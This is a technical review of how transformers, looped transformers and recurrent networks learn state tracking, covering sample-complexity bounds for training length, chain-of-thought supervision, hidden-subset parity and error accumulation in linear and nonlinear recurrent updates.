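The table shows how the requirements change with K for bit strings (s = 2) and a longest chain of C = 10. It gives the number of examples relative to the number needed with very long strings. The last row is this ratio multiplied by K, or the relative number of symbols in the training set.

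| Maximum length K | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| Relative number of examples | no guarantee | 1,024 | 52 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| Relative number of symbols | – | 10,240 | 622 | 99 | 34 | 28 | 31 | 40 |

When strings have length K = 10, only the string of ten ones reaches the end of the chain, and it appears on average once in 1,024 random strings. At K = 20, more than half of random strings reach the end. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of examples needed about 600-fold. Each example is twice as long, so the total number of symbols, or tokens, falls about 300-fold.

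Doubling the length again, from 20 to 40, reduces the number of examples by only 41%, so the total number of symbols increases. Once most strings reach the end of the chain, extra length adds little and it is better to use more strings. In this example, the total is lowest at K = 25. More generally, Henry and colleagues show that, under their bound, K = sC never requires more than twice the lowest possible total.

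The difference is just as large for a fixed number of examples. If N is large enough to keep the error at the training length below 0.1%, the bound on the error for longer strings is above 100% at K = 10, and so guarantees nothing, but it falls to 1.3% at K = 15 and 0.34% at K = 20.

### Tests on trained transformers

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions by training ordinary 32-bit transformers with a standard optimiser. They used three families of tasks, each with a parameter k that makes the task harder.

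| Family | What the network has to report | Values of k compared |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating blocks | whether the string starts with a and has at least k blocks of repeated letters (aabbba has three) | 4 to 7 |
| Alphabet | whether all k symbols have appeared | 10, 12, 15, 20 |
| Induction head | which of the k symbols have followed earlier occurrences of the current one | 5 to 8 |

The alphabet task shows why length matters. With 15 equally likely symbols, only about 1 in 560 strings of length 20 contains all of them, so a network trained on strings of that length gets very few examples whose answer is "yes". The proportion rises to about 1 in 11 at length 30 and about 4 in 5 at length 62.

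Henry and colleagues trained ten networks in each setting and kept only those with perfect accuracy on the training strings, as the theory assumes. They tested each remaining network on 2,000 new strings, many of them five times as long as the training strings. A string counted as correct only if the network got every output right.

Harder tasks in each family generally needed both longer strings and more of them. Henry and colleagues varied length and number together on one task from each family: six blocks, 15 symbols, and the induction task with seven symbols. The most efficient combinations that reached 75% accuracy on strings five times the training length typically used fewer, longer strings. Longer strings also did better when the total number of tokens was fixed. Because the networks received a correct answer at every position, fixing the number of tokens also fixed the number of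 answers, so the benefit of length did not come only from having more answers.

The predictions about the student's size were less accurate. Under the bounds, larger students may need more data, but widening the student made little visible difference and sometimes improved learning. Adding layers clearly hurt on the alphabet task but sometimes helped on the others. The size of the teacher, and so the difficulty of the task, predicted the amount of data needed better than the student's size did.

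### Limits of the bound

The experiments support the shape of the trade-off but not its numbers, because the constants in the theorem are far too large for practical predictions. The C of 10 in the worked example applies to one pair of networks, but the theorem's C must cover every student the learner might choose. Henry and colleagues proved that any such C must grow at least in proportion to how many different numbers the network can store, which is about four billion for a 32-bit format.

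The learner is also idealised. Guess and Check draws weights at random, so it is more likely to find solutions that occupy a large share of the possible weights. Nobody trains transformers this way, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find a network that fits.

The main theorem leaves out positional encodings, which nearly all language models use in some form. An extension imitates some effects of these encodings by adding attention heads that see only the last W positions. But the requirements grow quickly, because moving the automaton forward may then need a particular sequence of symbols. With two layers, W = 1 and bit strings, the guaranteed chance of progress falls from 1/2 per symbol to 1/8 per block of three symbols.

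The most important limit for state tracking is the restriction to loop-free automata. This excludes some tasks on which transformers handle longer strings, such as majority, which needs an unbounded count, and nested brackets, which repeatedly return to depth zero. It also excludes the flip-flop, because a stored bit can change from 0 to 1 and back.

A parity automaton returns to its starting state after every second 1, and a permutation automaton does so whenever the objects are back in their original order. No loop-free automaton can represent either, so the theorem doesn't cover these tasks, on which shortcuts fail most clearly. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a transformer needed more parity examples as the training strings got longer, although the test strings got longer too.

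## How supervised intermediate steps change the data needed

Henry and colleagues' bound doesn't cover parity and permutations because the automata for these tasks return to earlier states. These returns cause no difficulty if the model writes down each state, because it can then compute the next state from the last one written and one input symbol. For example, a parity problem with 1,000 bits becomes 1,000 very small problems. Writing down the states can reduce the number of examples needed, partly because each example contains more information and training is easier.

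### One rule applied T times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the framework that most later theory uses. A next-token rule f takes a string of any length and returns one token. The model appends this token to the string and repeats the process, applying f T times in total. The T new tokens form the chain, and the last one is the answer. For the parity of 1 0 1 1, the chain of running parities is 1 1 0 1 and the answer is 1.

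The learner has a set F of candidate rules, one of which is correct. Each training example contains the input with either the answer alone or the whole chain. In both cases, the test is whether the learner predicts the answer for new inputs.

The model uses the same f at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. In 2023, Eran Malach studied a version in which each step could have its own rule. The number of examples needed in that version grows in proportion to T, and Joshi and colleagues point out that this growth is unavoidable without a shared rule.

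If F is finite, the number of examples doesn't have to grow with T, even when the learner sees only answers. Joshi and colleagues proved that

(2/ε) · (log |F| + log(1/δ))

examples are enough to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can pick any candidate that fits the examples.

For instance, the version of S5 that Liu and colleagues used has 960 combinations of state and input symbol, each with 120 possible next states. That makes 120^960 candidate rules, a number whose logarithm is about 4,600. About 92,000 examples are therefore enough for an error of 10% with 95% confidence, regardless of input length. But this assumes that the learner considers only semiautomata of this size and can find one that fits the examples. A transformer can represent many other rules, and training may not find a suitable one.

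### What final answers leave out

For larger sets of rules, the bounds use the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every combination of yes and no answers. When the training data contain only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T, because there are up to 2^T possible chains between an input and its answer, and two candidate rules may differ on any of them. Joshi and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to d · T is enough, and that some sets of rules need that many.

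*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example with d = 1. Each rule has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the start of that sequence, the rule returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. For instance, the sequence might start 0 0 0 1 0 1, with T = 3.

| Input | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 |
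| 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 |

The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth bits of the sequence. These bits can take any values, so knowing two of them doesn't help to predict the third. With T steps, there are T such inputs, so the VC dimension of the answers is T, even though the rule's VC dimension is 1. However, the chain for 0 0 0 contains all three answers.

Linear growth in T is the worst case. Hanneke and colleagues proved that almost any rate between constant and linear can occur. If r(T) never decreases and r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), there is a set of rules for which the VC dimension of the answers lies between r(T) and 2r(T).

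To get a rate of √T, for example, they would allow ones only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, or at these positions shifted by the same amount. Any T consecutive positions then include at most about √T that can vary. They also proved that no single measure of a set of rules can both identify every case of slower-than-linear growth and give a useful limit on its rate.

### Why chain length drops out

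A chain of T tokens gives the learner T training pairs, each a string and its correct next token, so m chains give mT pairs. Rules with VC dimension d can label the strings in at most about (mT)^d ways. Joshi and colleagues used the logarithm of this count to prove that about d log T chains are enough for a fixed error and confidence.

Hanneke and colleagues removed the logarithm, and two later papers improved the remaining factor. For binary tokens, the bounds grow as follows, leaving out the dependence on error and confidence.

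| Result | Chains needed | How the learner works |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | d log T | picks any rule that fits all the chains |
| Hanneke and colleagues, April 2026 | about d · d*, where d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) | takes a majority vote of rules fitted to small subsets |
| Li, July 2026 | d | builds a large graph of possible chains for each new input |
| Altabaa and colleagues, November 2026 | d | takes a majority vote of rules fitted to random resamples |

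Li (2026) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that learning to produce a whole chain takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to produce one token. This is surprising because a single wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong, and a longer chain has more places for an error. However, longer training chains also provide more correct steps to learn from.

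Li's method is far too slow for practical use. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate with a much simpler method, which fits several rules to random resamples of the training chains and chooses each token by majority vote. For T = 1,000 and a 1% chance of failure, 18 rules are enough. Each rule may make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but different rules tend to make mistakes at different steps, so the majority is usually right at every step.

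Without voting, the number of chains needed can still depend on T, the number of steps. Li proved that a learner that picks one rule consistent with the chains sometimes needs d log T chains. Ordinary training also produces a single model, so it may need more chains as T grows, but the increase is small because going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log T.

None of these results covers generalisation to longer sequences. They all assume that training and test inputs have the same T and come from the same distribution, so they don't guarantee that a model trained on chains of 40 steps will work on chains of 41.

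They also do not imply that a transformer needs the same number of examples for state tracking at every length. In state tracking, the chain gets longer as the input does, and d may grow too. If a rule combines only the last state with the next input symbol, there are few cases to learn. A transformer that reads the whole input first can also represent rules that find the next input symbol differently for every input length. This wider range of possible rules is consistent with the interference between lengths that Ebrahimi and colleagues measured.

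### How much a chain reveals

The bounds above treat an error anywhere in the chain as seriously as a wrong answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much the chains help a learner predict the answer. Let h* be the correct rule and h another candidate. Their measure is

I(ε) = min over h of −log Pr[h and h* give the same chain and the same answer],

where the minimum covers every candidate that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of inputs. (Strictly, it is an infimum, since there may be infinitely many candidates.) For a finite set H of candidates, the number of examples needed is then about log |H| / I(ε), compared with log |H| / ε for answers alone.

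Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs but the wrong chain of intermediate steps on 50% of inputs. An example that shows only the answer has a 1% chance of exposing the rule as wrong, so it takes 459 examples to expose it with 99% probability. If the examples include the chain, seven are enough. A chain that just copies the input is the same for every candidate rule, so including it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

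Altabaa and colleagues calculated I(ε) for finite automata and for repeated linear threshold rules. In simulations, the amount of data needed closely matched the predictions.

Chains can also rule out candidates that happen to give the right answers at the training length. The parity rule that flips its state at every 0 gives the right answers at even lengths such as 10, but its first state is always wrong, so a single chain rules it out. I(ε) doesn't measure this benefit, because the rule always answers correctly at length 10. The benefit appears only at odd test lengths.

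### Finding a hidden subset

Much of the evidence on chains comes from a different parity problem, in which the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of k of the n input bits, and the learner has to find that subset. In ordinary parity every bit counts, so the difficulty lies in combining all the bits and in doing so at other lengths. Most experiments on hidden subsets keep the length fixed.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, illustrate the task with five bits, of which only the first, second and fourth matter. For the input 0 1 0 1 0, the chain adds these three bits one at a time, modulo 2, giving 0, then 1, then the answer, 0.

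Without the chain, no single input bit is correlated with the answer, and neither is any incomplete group of the hidden bits, so a learner that has found two of the three bits does no better than one that has found none. With the chain, each new token depends only on the previous token and one input bit. Given the previous token, that bit is the only one correlated with the new token, so training can find it directly. If six of 20 bits matter, the learner makes six choices among 20 bits instead of one choice among 38,760 subsets.

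Wen and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers on 30-bit inputs, using new examples at every step, until the models made no errors on the test set. Without chains, the number of examples needed grew exponentially as k rose from 1 to 4. With chains, it grew roughly linearly. On 100-bit inputs, training without chains exceeded the limit of ten million examples for k ≥ 4, while a one-layer transformer with chains learned the task for every k they tried between 20 and 100. At k = 100 every bit matters, so the task is ordinary parity, but only for 100-bit inputs.

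They also proved a similar gap for simplified transformers when k is slightly smaller than n. These networks can represent the function without a chain, but if training uses less than about nk bits of memory and makes only a fixed number of passes over the data, they need a number of examples exponential in k to do better than guessing. With chains, about n examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. After training, attention at each step falls almost entirely on the correct hidden bit.

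### Too little information or too hard to learn

The exponential requirement arises even though the answers contain enough information to identify the correct subset from few examples. Any two different subsets give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. If six of 20 bits matter, the chance that any wrong six-bit subset still fits after 26 random examples is below 0.1%.

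A learner can also find the relevant bits without checking every subset. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which bits matter. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, finds these unknowns from slightly more than n examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that this needs a number of examples proportional to n and about n³ steps. Gaussian elimination has to store about n equations of n bits each, so it doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' memory limit.

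For 20 bits with six that matter, the difference is large:

| Method | Different examples used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking all subsets, answers only | 26 | correct subset with over 99.9% probability |
| Gaussian elimination, answers only | 30 | correct subset with over 99.9% probability |
| Transformers, answers only, up to 1,000 passes | 10,000 | almost all sizes reached perfect accuracy |
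| Four-layer transformer, answers only, repeated passes | 50,000 | perfect accuracy |
| Four-layer transformer, answers only | 1,000,000 | failed to learn |
| Transformer with chains, 5 passes | 10,000 | perfect accuracy |

The first two rows follow from the arithmetic above, and the transformer results come from Wen and colleagues. The transformer failed with a million examples, which include more than half of all possible inputs, though it succeeded with a twentieth as many. The problem was therefore optimisation. Wen and colleagues found that attention became concentrated in the successful runs but stayed spread out in the failed one.

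Kim and Suzuki proved a version of this difficulty for gradient-based training. They assumed that k is proportional to n and that the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors. Without intermediate steps, no method that uses a polynomial number of such gradients can reliably learn the hidden subset, even from exponentially many examples. Different subsets produce almost the same average gradient, so tiny errors hide the difference.

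Kim and Suzuki showed that a one-layer transformer trained with intermediate steps can learn parity in a single gradient update. This result requires teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier values as input at each step. The model's design also makes the task easier, because the feedforward part already computes the parity of two bits and only the attention has to learn which values to combine. They also proved that training can succeed without teacher forcing in a logarithmic number of updates, if extra data lets the model check its intermediate results.

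Intermediate steps also mainly save computation for repeated linear threshold rules, which output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is at least zero. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, note that about d² answers contain enough information for any number of steps T, for a fixed error and confidence. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from the answers alone, while learning from chains is computationally easy.

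When N* is measured by training a transformer, it reflects both kinds of difficulty. The second kind explains why Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer failed to learn ordinary parity from answers alone, even when trained on nearly every possible string.

### Guiding a transformer to the iterative solution

Writing states down makes an iterative solution possible, but a transformer may not learn one. Liu and colleagues tested this with a scratchpad that places each state immediately after its input symbol. For the input 1 0 1 1, the sequence is

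1 **1** 0 **1** 1 **0** 1 **1**,

with the states in bold. During training, the model sees the correct earlier states. In use, it fills in its own states one at a time.

Unlike in chain-of-thought supervision, the symbol the model needs is always the latest one, and the previous state is just before it, however long the input is.

The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings. The transformer can ignore the written states and compute the parity of all the bits directly, as it would without a scratchpad. Updating the previous state with each new bit gives the same correct states in training, so the training loss doesn't favour this iterative method.

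Liu and colleagues added a recency bias, which lowers attention scores for more distant positions. If the model could see only the latest symbol and the latest state, it would have to update the state step by step. The bias pushes the model towards this solution without ruling out others. On its own, a recency bias would probably not help with parity, because the answer depends equally on every bit.

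With both changes, transformers trained on 40-symbol strings made no errors on parity or nested brackets at any tested length up to 128. They matched the LSTM's accuracy on these tests and when the share of ones changed, but lost the shortcut's speed entirely.

### Proofs for chains longer than those in training

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that ordinary gradient descent can find a step-by-step solution that extends to longer problems. The proof is for a one-layer transformer without positional encoding. Each problem is a list of linked variables, such as

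b = a + 2, c = b + 5, d = c + 1, a = 3,

with addition modulo 6. The model writes b = 5, then c = 4, then d = 5. For each step, it has to find the clause that defines the next variable and the value it has just written. The names show where to look, so the model can search for them at any length.

The length of problems that the transformer can solve depends on the task. In addition modulo 6, exactly one operation leads from any given state to any other. For example, only adding 3 leads from 2 to 5. When a task has this property, a transformer trained on problems of constant length can solve much longer ones, up to a power of the maximum length that the setting allows.

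The second task applies permutations of five objects but tracks the place of only one. Of the 120 permutations, 24 move an object from place 2 to place 5. Training leaves attention less concentrated on the relevant clauses, and the transformer generalises only to lengths a constant factor longer than those in training. Experiments showed the same contrast between the two tasks. The chain makes each update simple, but the difficulty of finding the right item among many again limits generalisation.

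Self-training can extend this limit. The model writes chains for problems twice as long as those it has learned and trains on them as if they were correct, which makes it accurate enough to double the length again. Eight rounds would take it from length 4 to length 1,024. In the experiments, several rounds brought the permutation task up to the level of modular addition. The method depends on the model's chains being correct at the doubled length before it trains on them, and the proof guarantees this only for this setting.

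### Correct chains from several sources

Most of the theory above assumes that one rule produced all the chains. In practice, training sets combine solutions written by different people and models. For example, a correct parity chain can process the bits from the left or from the right. For 1 0 1 1, the first order gives 1 1 0 1 and the second gives 1 0 0 1. Both end in the right answer, but the training data now contains two different continuations after the first 1.

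Joshi and colleagues proved that mixing chains from several teachers can make an easy problem hard. They considered two teachers that always agree on the answer but provide chains for different parts of the input space. Each training chain is labelled with its teacher, so the learner can train a separate predictor for each one. But each predictor is reliable only on the kind of input its teacher handled, and the learner may be unable to determine which predictor to use on a new input. For linear threshold rules, Joshi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can learn the task in general, assuming that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard.

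Parity doesn't have this problem, because chains in either direction use all four combinations of state and input, and the resulting rule works on every string. The proof means that checking each chain for correctness may not be enough, but it concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that mixed chains usually prevent learning.

An unlabelled mixture can be hard to learn from even when a small sample from one source would be enough. Choosing which chains to collect during training helps. Joshi and colleagues give an efficient method in which the number of chains from each source doesn't grow as the target error shrinks.

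### The price of writing out the steps

During training, the sequence already contains the correct states, so a transformer can still process all positions at once. In use, the model has to generate each state before it can compute the next, so the depth of the computation is again proportional to T. To track 1,000 symbols with one token per state, a 12-layer transformer has to run 1,000 times in succession, for a total of 12,000 layers, while an associative scan takes ten rounds.

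The chain also takes up space in the context window. If each symbol and each state is one token, an input of 600,000 symbols fits in V4-Pro's one-million-token context, but the input and its chain together do not. A recurrent network takes as many sequential steps but keeps the state internally, so it doesn't have to write it out.

Some chains allow more parallel computation. Kim and Suzuki's intermediate values form a binary tree, much like an associative scan, so a model can compute all the values at one level together. For k hidden bits, the model still produces k − 1 values but needs only about log k rounds. This saves time only if the model can generate several tokens at once.

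The model can also make mistakes in the chain. In parity, one wrong state makes all the later ones wrong unless another mistake reverses it. If errors are independent and each step is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is completely correct only 37% of the time. To get 99% of such chains right, the model can make only about one error per 100,000 steps. Teacher forcing doesn't prepare the model for its own mistakes, because the earlier states are always correct in training.

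Supervising intermediate steps also requires correct chains of steps to train on. For parity or permutations, a short program can generate as many as needed. For a task with no known procedure, people or other models have to write and check the steps, and the reduction in training examples has to justify that work.

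## What recurrence recovers and what it costs in computation

Recurrent designs keep the state in internal vectors, so the model doesn't have to write a chain of thought or learn from one. How much this extends the sequence length the model can handle depends on where the recurrence runs and how exact each update is.

### Repeating layers or passing a state along

Mozer and colleagues distinguish recurrence over depth from recurrence over time. A looped transformer recurs over depth, applying the same block of layers to the whole sequence several times. Each pass handles all positions in parallel. An LSTM recurs over time, passing a state from each token to the next.

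Only recurrence over time can apply an arbitrary update rule to inputs of unlimited length. In a looped transformer, as in an ordinary one, each new state has to be computed in a later layer than the state before it. Looping a four-layer block ten times gives 40 layers of computation from four layers of weights, but at one update per layer, it can apply only 40 updates. Longer inputs need more loops. For an input of length T, an associative scan would need about log T loops, but a step-by-step solution needs about as many sequential steps as a recurrent network.

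Sharing weights between loops can still make a solution easier to learn, because the network has to learn each operation only once. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tests this with a task in which the model follows a number of links from a starting node and reports where it ends up. A four-layer block looped eight times learned the task with every random seed, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer trained in the same way never did. The 32-layer model learned the task only when the learning rate was lowered or its intermediate layers were supervised, so it was deep enough but harder to train.

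### How far looping extends the range

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how looping affects length generalisation. In the task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of people swap balls, and the model must report who holds which colour at the end. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps and gave only the final answer. The looped models ran their block once per swap.

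The table gives the percentage of sequences for which the model got all five colours right, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer block, looped | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Seven ordinary layers, about the same computation | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Wider four-layer block, looped | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Twelve ordinary layers, equally wide | 38.1 | 0.0 |

All the models were perfect on new sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. Looping let models handle much longer sequences than adding ordinary layers did, but at 40 to 80 swaps every model was close to guessing.

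The results also depended heavily on how the input represented each swap and its position. For the one-layer looped block, exact accuracy was:

| Each swap written as | Position encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tokens | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several tokens | sinusoidal | 100 | 0.3 |
| One token | none | 100 | 90.6 |
| One token | sinusoidal | 100 | 18.0 |

If a swap takes several tokens, the model has to work out which two people belong to the same swap before applying it. Without position information, the one-layer block couldn't learn to do this. Sinusoidal encoding solved that problem but tied the solution to positions seen in training. Ordinary text spreads a swap over several words, so the 90.6% comes from a format that would be rare in a language model's input.

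Jung and colleagues also tried an encoding that repeats, numbering the swaps 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In a six-layer looped block, accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps was 27.3% with this encoding and 19.3% without any encoding. But the runs without encoding ranged from 10.8% to 29.4%, so three runs are not enough to show that the repeating pattern helps. A pattern that repeats every five swaps reduced accuracy to 2.9%.

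Running more loops at test time helped a little at 20 to 40 swaps but made no real difference at 40 to 80. In a single trained model, 25% more loops raised accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, while three times as many loops raised it only to 24.4%. If each loop performed exactly one swap, the extra loops would not have helped.

Supplying the correct state at every position doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, a transformer looped once per symbol got 68.2% of S5 strings exactly right at length 40, within its training range, but none at length 100 or more. It had enough depth for one update per symbol, but its updates weren't exact.

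### Why looped models break down

To find out what goes wrong, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined looped transformers trained to follow up to 11 relations from a starting entity, comparing two existing designs. The single-slot design runs one loop per input token and keeps the current entity at the last position, where attention moves to the next relation in each loop. The moving-front design receives the input only once, and each new entity appears at the position of the relation that led to it.

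Both designs reused their learned operations for several steps beyond the training length, but then the information they relied on degraded. On inputs of 30 tokens, the single-slot model performed steps 12 to 19 correctly 5.5% of the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the slot's contents with those from the same loop of a run on just the first 20 tokens, accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6%. The model could still apply the relations, but the longer input had damaged the stored state.

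A stored value can also become unusable while remaining readable. In the moving-front model, a probe could still identify an early entity 96.9% of the time after further loops, but the model's score for applying the next relation to it had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector to the representation restored the score. The network therefore has to keep the correct value in a form that its next update can use. Liang and colleagues found little sign that the models recover from errors, so one wrong step usually makes the later steps wrong too.

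Correct answers on longer inputs don't always mean that a looped model has tracked every state, either. In another of their tasks, each step multiplies the state by a given number and adds 1, modulo M. For M = 50, multiplying by 10 and then by 5 gives

5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6,

which leaves 6 whatever s was. The model can then ignore everything before those two steps. With a prime modulus, only multiplying by 0 erases the past in this way. The single-slot design generalised to longer inputs for all the composite moduli tested, but for only one of the three primes. At M = 50, its early states were hard to find in the network even when its answers were right.

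### A state that passes from token to token

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* adds recurrence over time to a transformer. It divides eight layers into an encoder, which reads all the input tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which reads them in order. The decoder's final output at each token becomes part of its input at the next, so the path through the network gets longer as the sequence does.

Training on S5 used sequences of 32 operations, each a swap or no change, with the correct state given after each one. The 97.3% accuracy after 256 operations, mentioned earlier, came from a model with four layers in each part. At 512 operations, its accuracy fell to 55.7% and varied widely between runs. With only one decoder layer instead of four, accuracy at 256 operations was no better than guessing.

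The result applies only to swaps. When the inputs could be any of the 120 permutations, every model was close to guessing even at the training length. A recurrent network still has to learn the update it applies repeatedly. With all 120 permutations, that means learning 14,400 combinations of state and input, compared with 1,320 for swaps, and training lasted only 2,000 steps.

Parity was easier. A model with three decoder layers, trained on inputs of at most 40 bits with only the final answer as a target, had perfect accuracy at 256 bits in all three runs.

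The most direct measurement of the trade-off between speed and accuracy varies how often the decoder receives its earlier output. If the state changes only once every four tokens, the decoder can process those four tokens in parallel. The model has the same weights and sees the same data in each case, so only the update frequency differs. The table shows the results with four encoder and four decoder layers.

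| State fed back | Decoder layers in sequence, 64 tokens | Parity, 64 bits | S5, 48 operations | S5, 64 operations | Relative training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every token | 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| After every four tokens | 64 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 19.6% | 2.27 |
| Never | 4 | 50.2% | 7.3% | near 0.8% | about 4.2 |

For parity, updating every four tokens makes training more than twice as fast with almost no loss of accuracy at 64 bits. For S5, the same change removes most of the benefit of recurrence. This is probably because the decoder has to combine each group of four inputs in parallel. For parity, it only has to handle five possible counts of ones in each group, while for S5, four operations chosen from 11 can form 14,641 ordered sequences.

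The accuracy loss also depends on how the model divides its layers. With three decoder layers, updating every four tokens left S5 accuracy at 50.2% rather than 19.6%. With one decoder layer, the same update interval reduced accuracy to chance even on 64-bit parity.

The speeds come from single runs on CPUs, using arithmetic tasks rather than parity or S5. Speed rises much less than the number of sequential layers falls, because all three versions do about the same amount of arithmetic. The speed difference would probably be larger on hardware that can do more of that arithmetic in parallel.

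### Linear updates that a scan can combine

Some recurrent networks avoid the long wait by keeping the update linear in the old state:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where the input x_t determines the matrix A and the vector b. State-space models such as Mamba have this form. Two updates in a row give

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix and one vector. An associative scan can therefore combine all the updates in about log T rounds. If the network applied a curved function such as tanh after each update, two updates would no longer reduce to one of the same form.

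Combining two dense matrices of size d takes about d³ multiplications with the usual method, or two million for d = 128. Many models therefore use diagonal matrices, which multiply each entry of the state by its own number and take only d multiplications to combine. But that saving restricts what they can track:

- If the numbers can't be negative, as in Mamba, the update can't flip a sign, which rules out an exact parity solution at every length. Allowing negative numbers solves parity, because the model can multiply by −1 at every 1.
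- Counting modulo 3 requires complex numbers, which can rotate the state by 120 degrees.
- For permutations of three objects, one diagonal layer isn't enough, because changing the order of diagonal matrices doesn't change their product. Two layers can do it with the cascade of two counters described earlier.
- For five objects, no fixed number of diagonal layers is enough at every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

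With dense matrices that depend on the input, one layer is enough for S5. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, uses a cheaper kind of non-diagonal matrix, I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged and the input sets the number β and the vector k. For two objects, k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2 give

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0],

which swaps the two entries. With β = 1, the same formula replaces both entries with their average and loses their order. This is why the permitted range of β matters so much.

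Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, proved that four layers of DeltaNet, or of the similar model RWKV-7, can simulate any finite automaton. They also showed that every linear recurrent network can run almost as fast in parallel as a transformer. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, they put the extra parallel time at a factor of about 3. The best known parallel method for nonlinear recurrent networks with O(log T) bits of precision, where T is the input length, needs a depth proportional to (log T)². For these lengths, (log T)² is 256 to 400, while log T is 16 to 20.

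Nonlinear networks can do more in return. Merrill and colleagues use a task in which the input lists arrows between numbered points, sorted by starting point, with at most one arrow leaving each point. The model must decide whether the arrows lead from a given start to a given target. A nonlinear network can solve this by storing the current point and updating it whenever an arrow starts there. The number of points grows with the input, so a fixed-size matrix can't keep a separate entry for each one. Under standard assumptions about parallel computation, no linear recurrent network can solve the task at every size.

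In their experiments, all the models learned this task for up to 100 points, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect for up to 300 points. On multiplying long sequences of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also generalised well to longer inputs, while the transformer and Mamba did poorly. These results qualify the view of Mozer and colleagues that tracking state without limit requires sequential training. Their view holds for arbitrary updates, but linear networks can represent every finite semiautomaton and still train in parallel.

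### How small errors build up

A model that can represent the right update may still be inaccurate on long inputs. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a linear update that handles every state exactly can't correct errors that move the model's representation from one state towards another.

Parity shows how a nonlinear update can remove errors in a recurrent network's hidden state. Suppose the state is 1 for even and −1 for odd, and each 1 in the input multiplies it by −1. If the state has drifted to 0.8, two ones take it to −0.8 and back to 0.8, so the error remains. If the network instead multiplies the state by −3 and then applies tanh at each 1, its two states settle near 0.995 and −0.995. Starting from 0.8, two ones now give −0.984 and then 0.995.

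The general proof uses a series of inputs that returns every state to itself, such as the same swap twice. If c and c′ are the hidden vectors for two different states, the combined linear update must map c to c and c′ to c′, so it leaves the difference c − c′, and any error in that direction, unchanged.

A trained network makes a small error at each update, and these errors add up if they tend to point the same way. If two states are a distance M apart, and the network drifts η further towards the second each time it should return to the first, then after about M/(2η) returns it is halfway between them and its state is ambiguous. With M = 1 and η = 0.001, that takes 500 returns.

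Chung and colleagues tested this by training networks on sequences of at most 60 symbols and evaluating them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table shows the longest tested length at which the best two-layer network of each kind stayed at least 90% accurate. A dash means the network didn't learn the task even at length 60.

| Network | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Permutations of three |
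|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no recurrence | 60 | 60 | – |
| Mamba | diagonal, no negative numbers | 60 | 60 | – |
| Mamba-3 | diagonal, complex numbers | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | diagonal, negative numbers allowed | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | non-diagonal, set by the input | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Linear RNN | one dense matrix for all inputs | 100 | 60 | – |
| Token-gated RNN | dense matrix, scaled by the input | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
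| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

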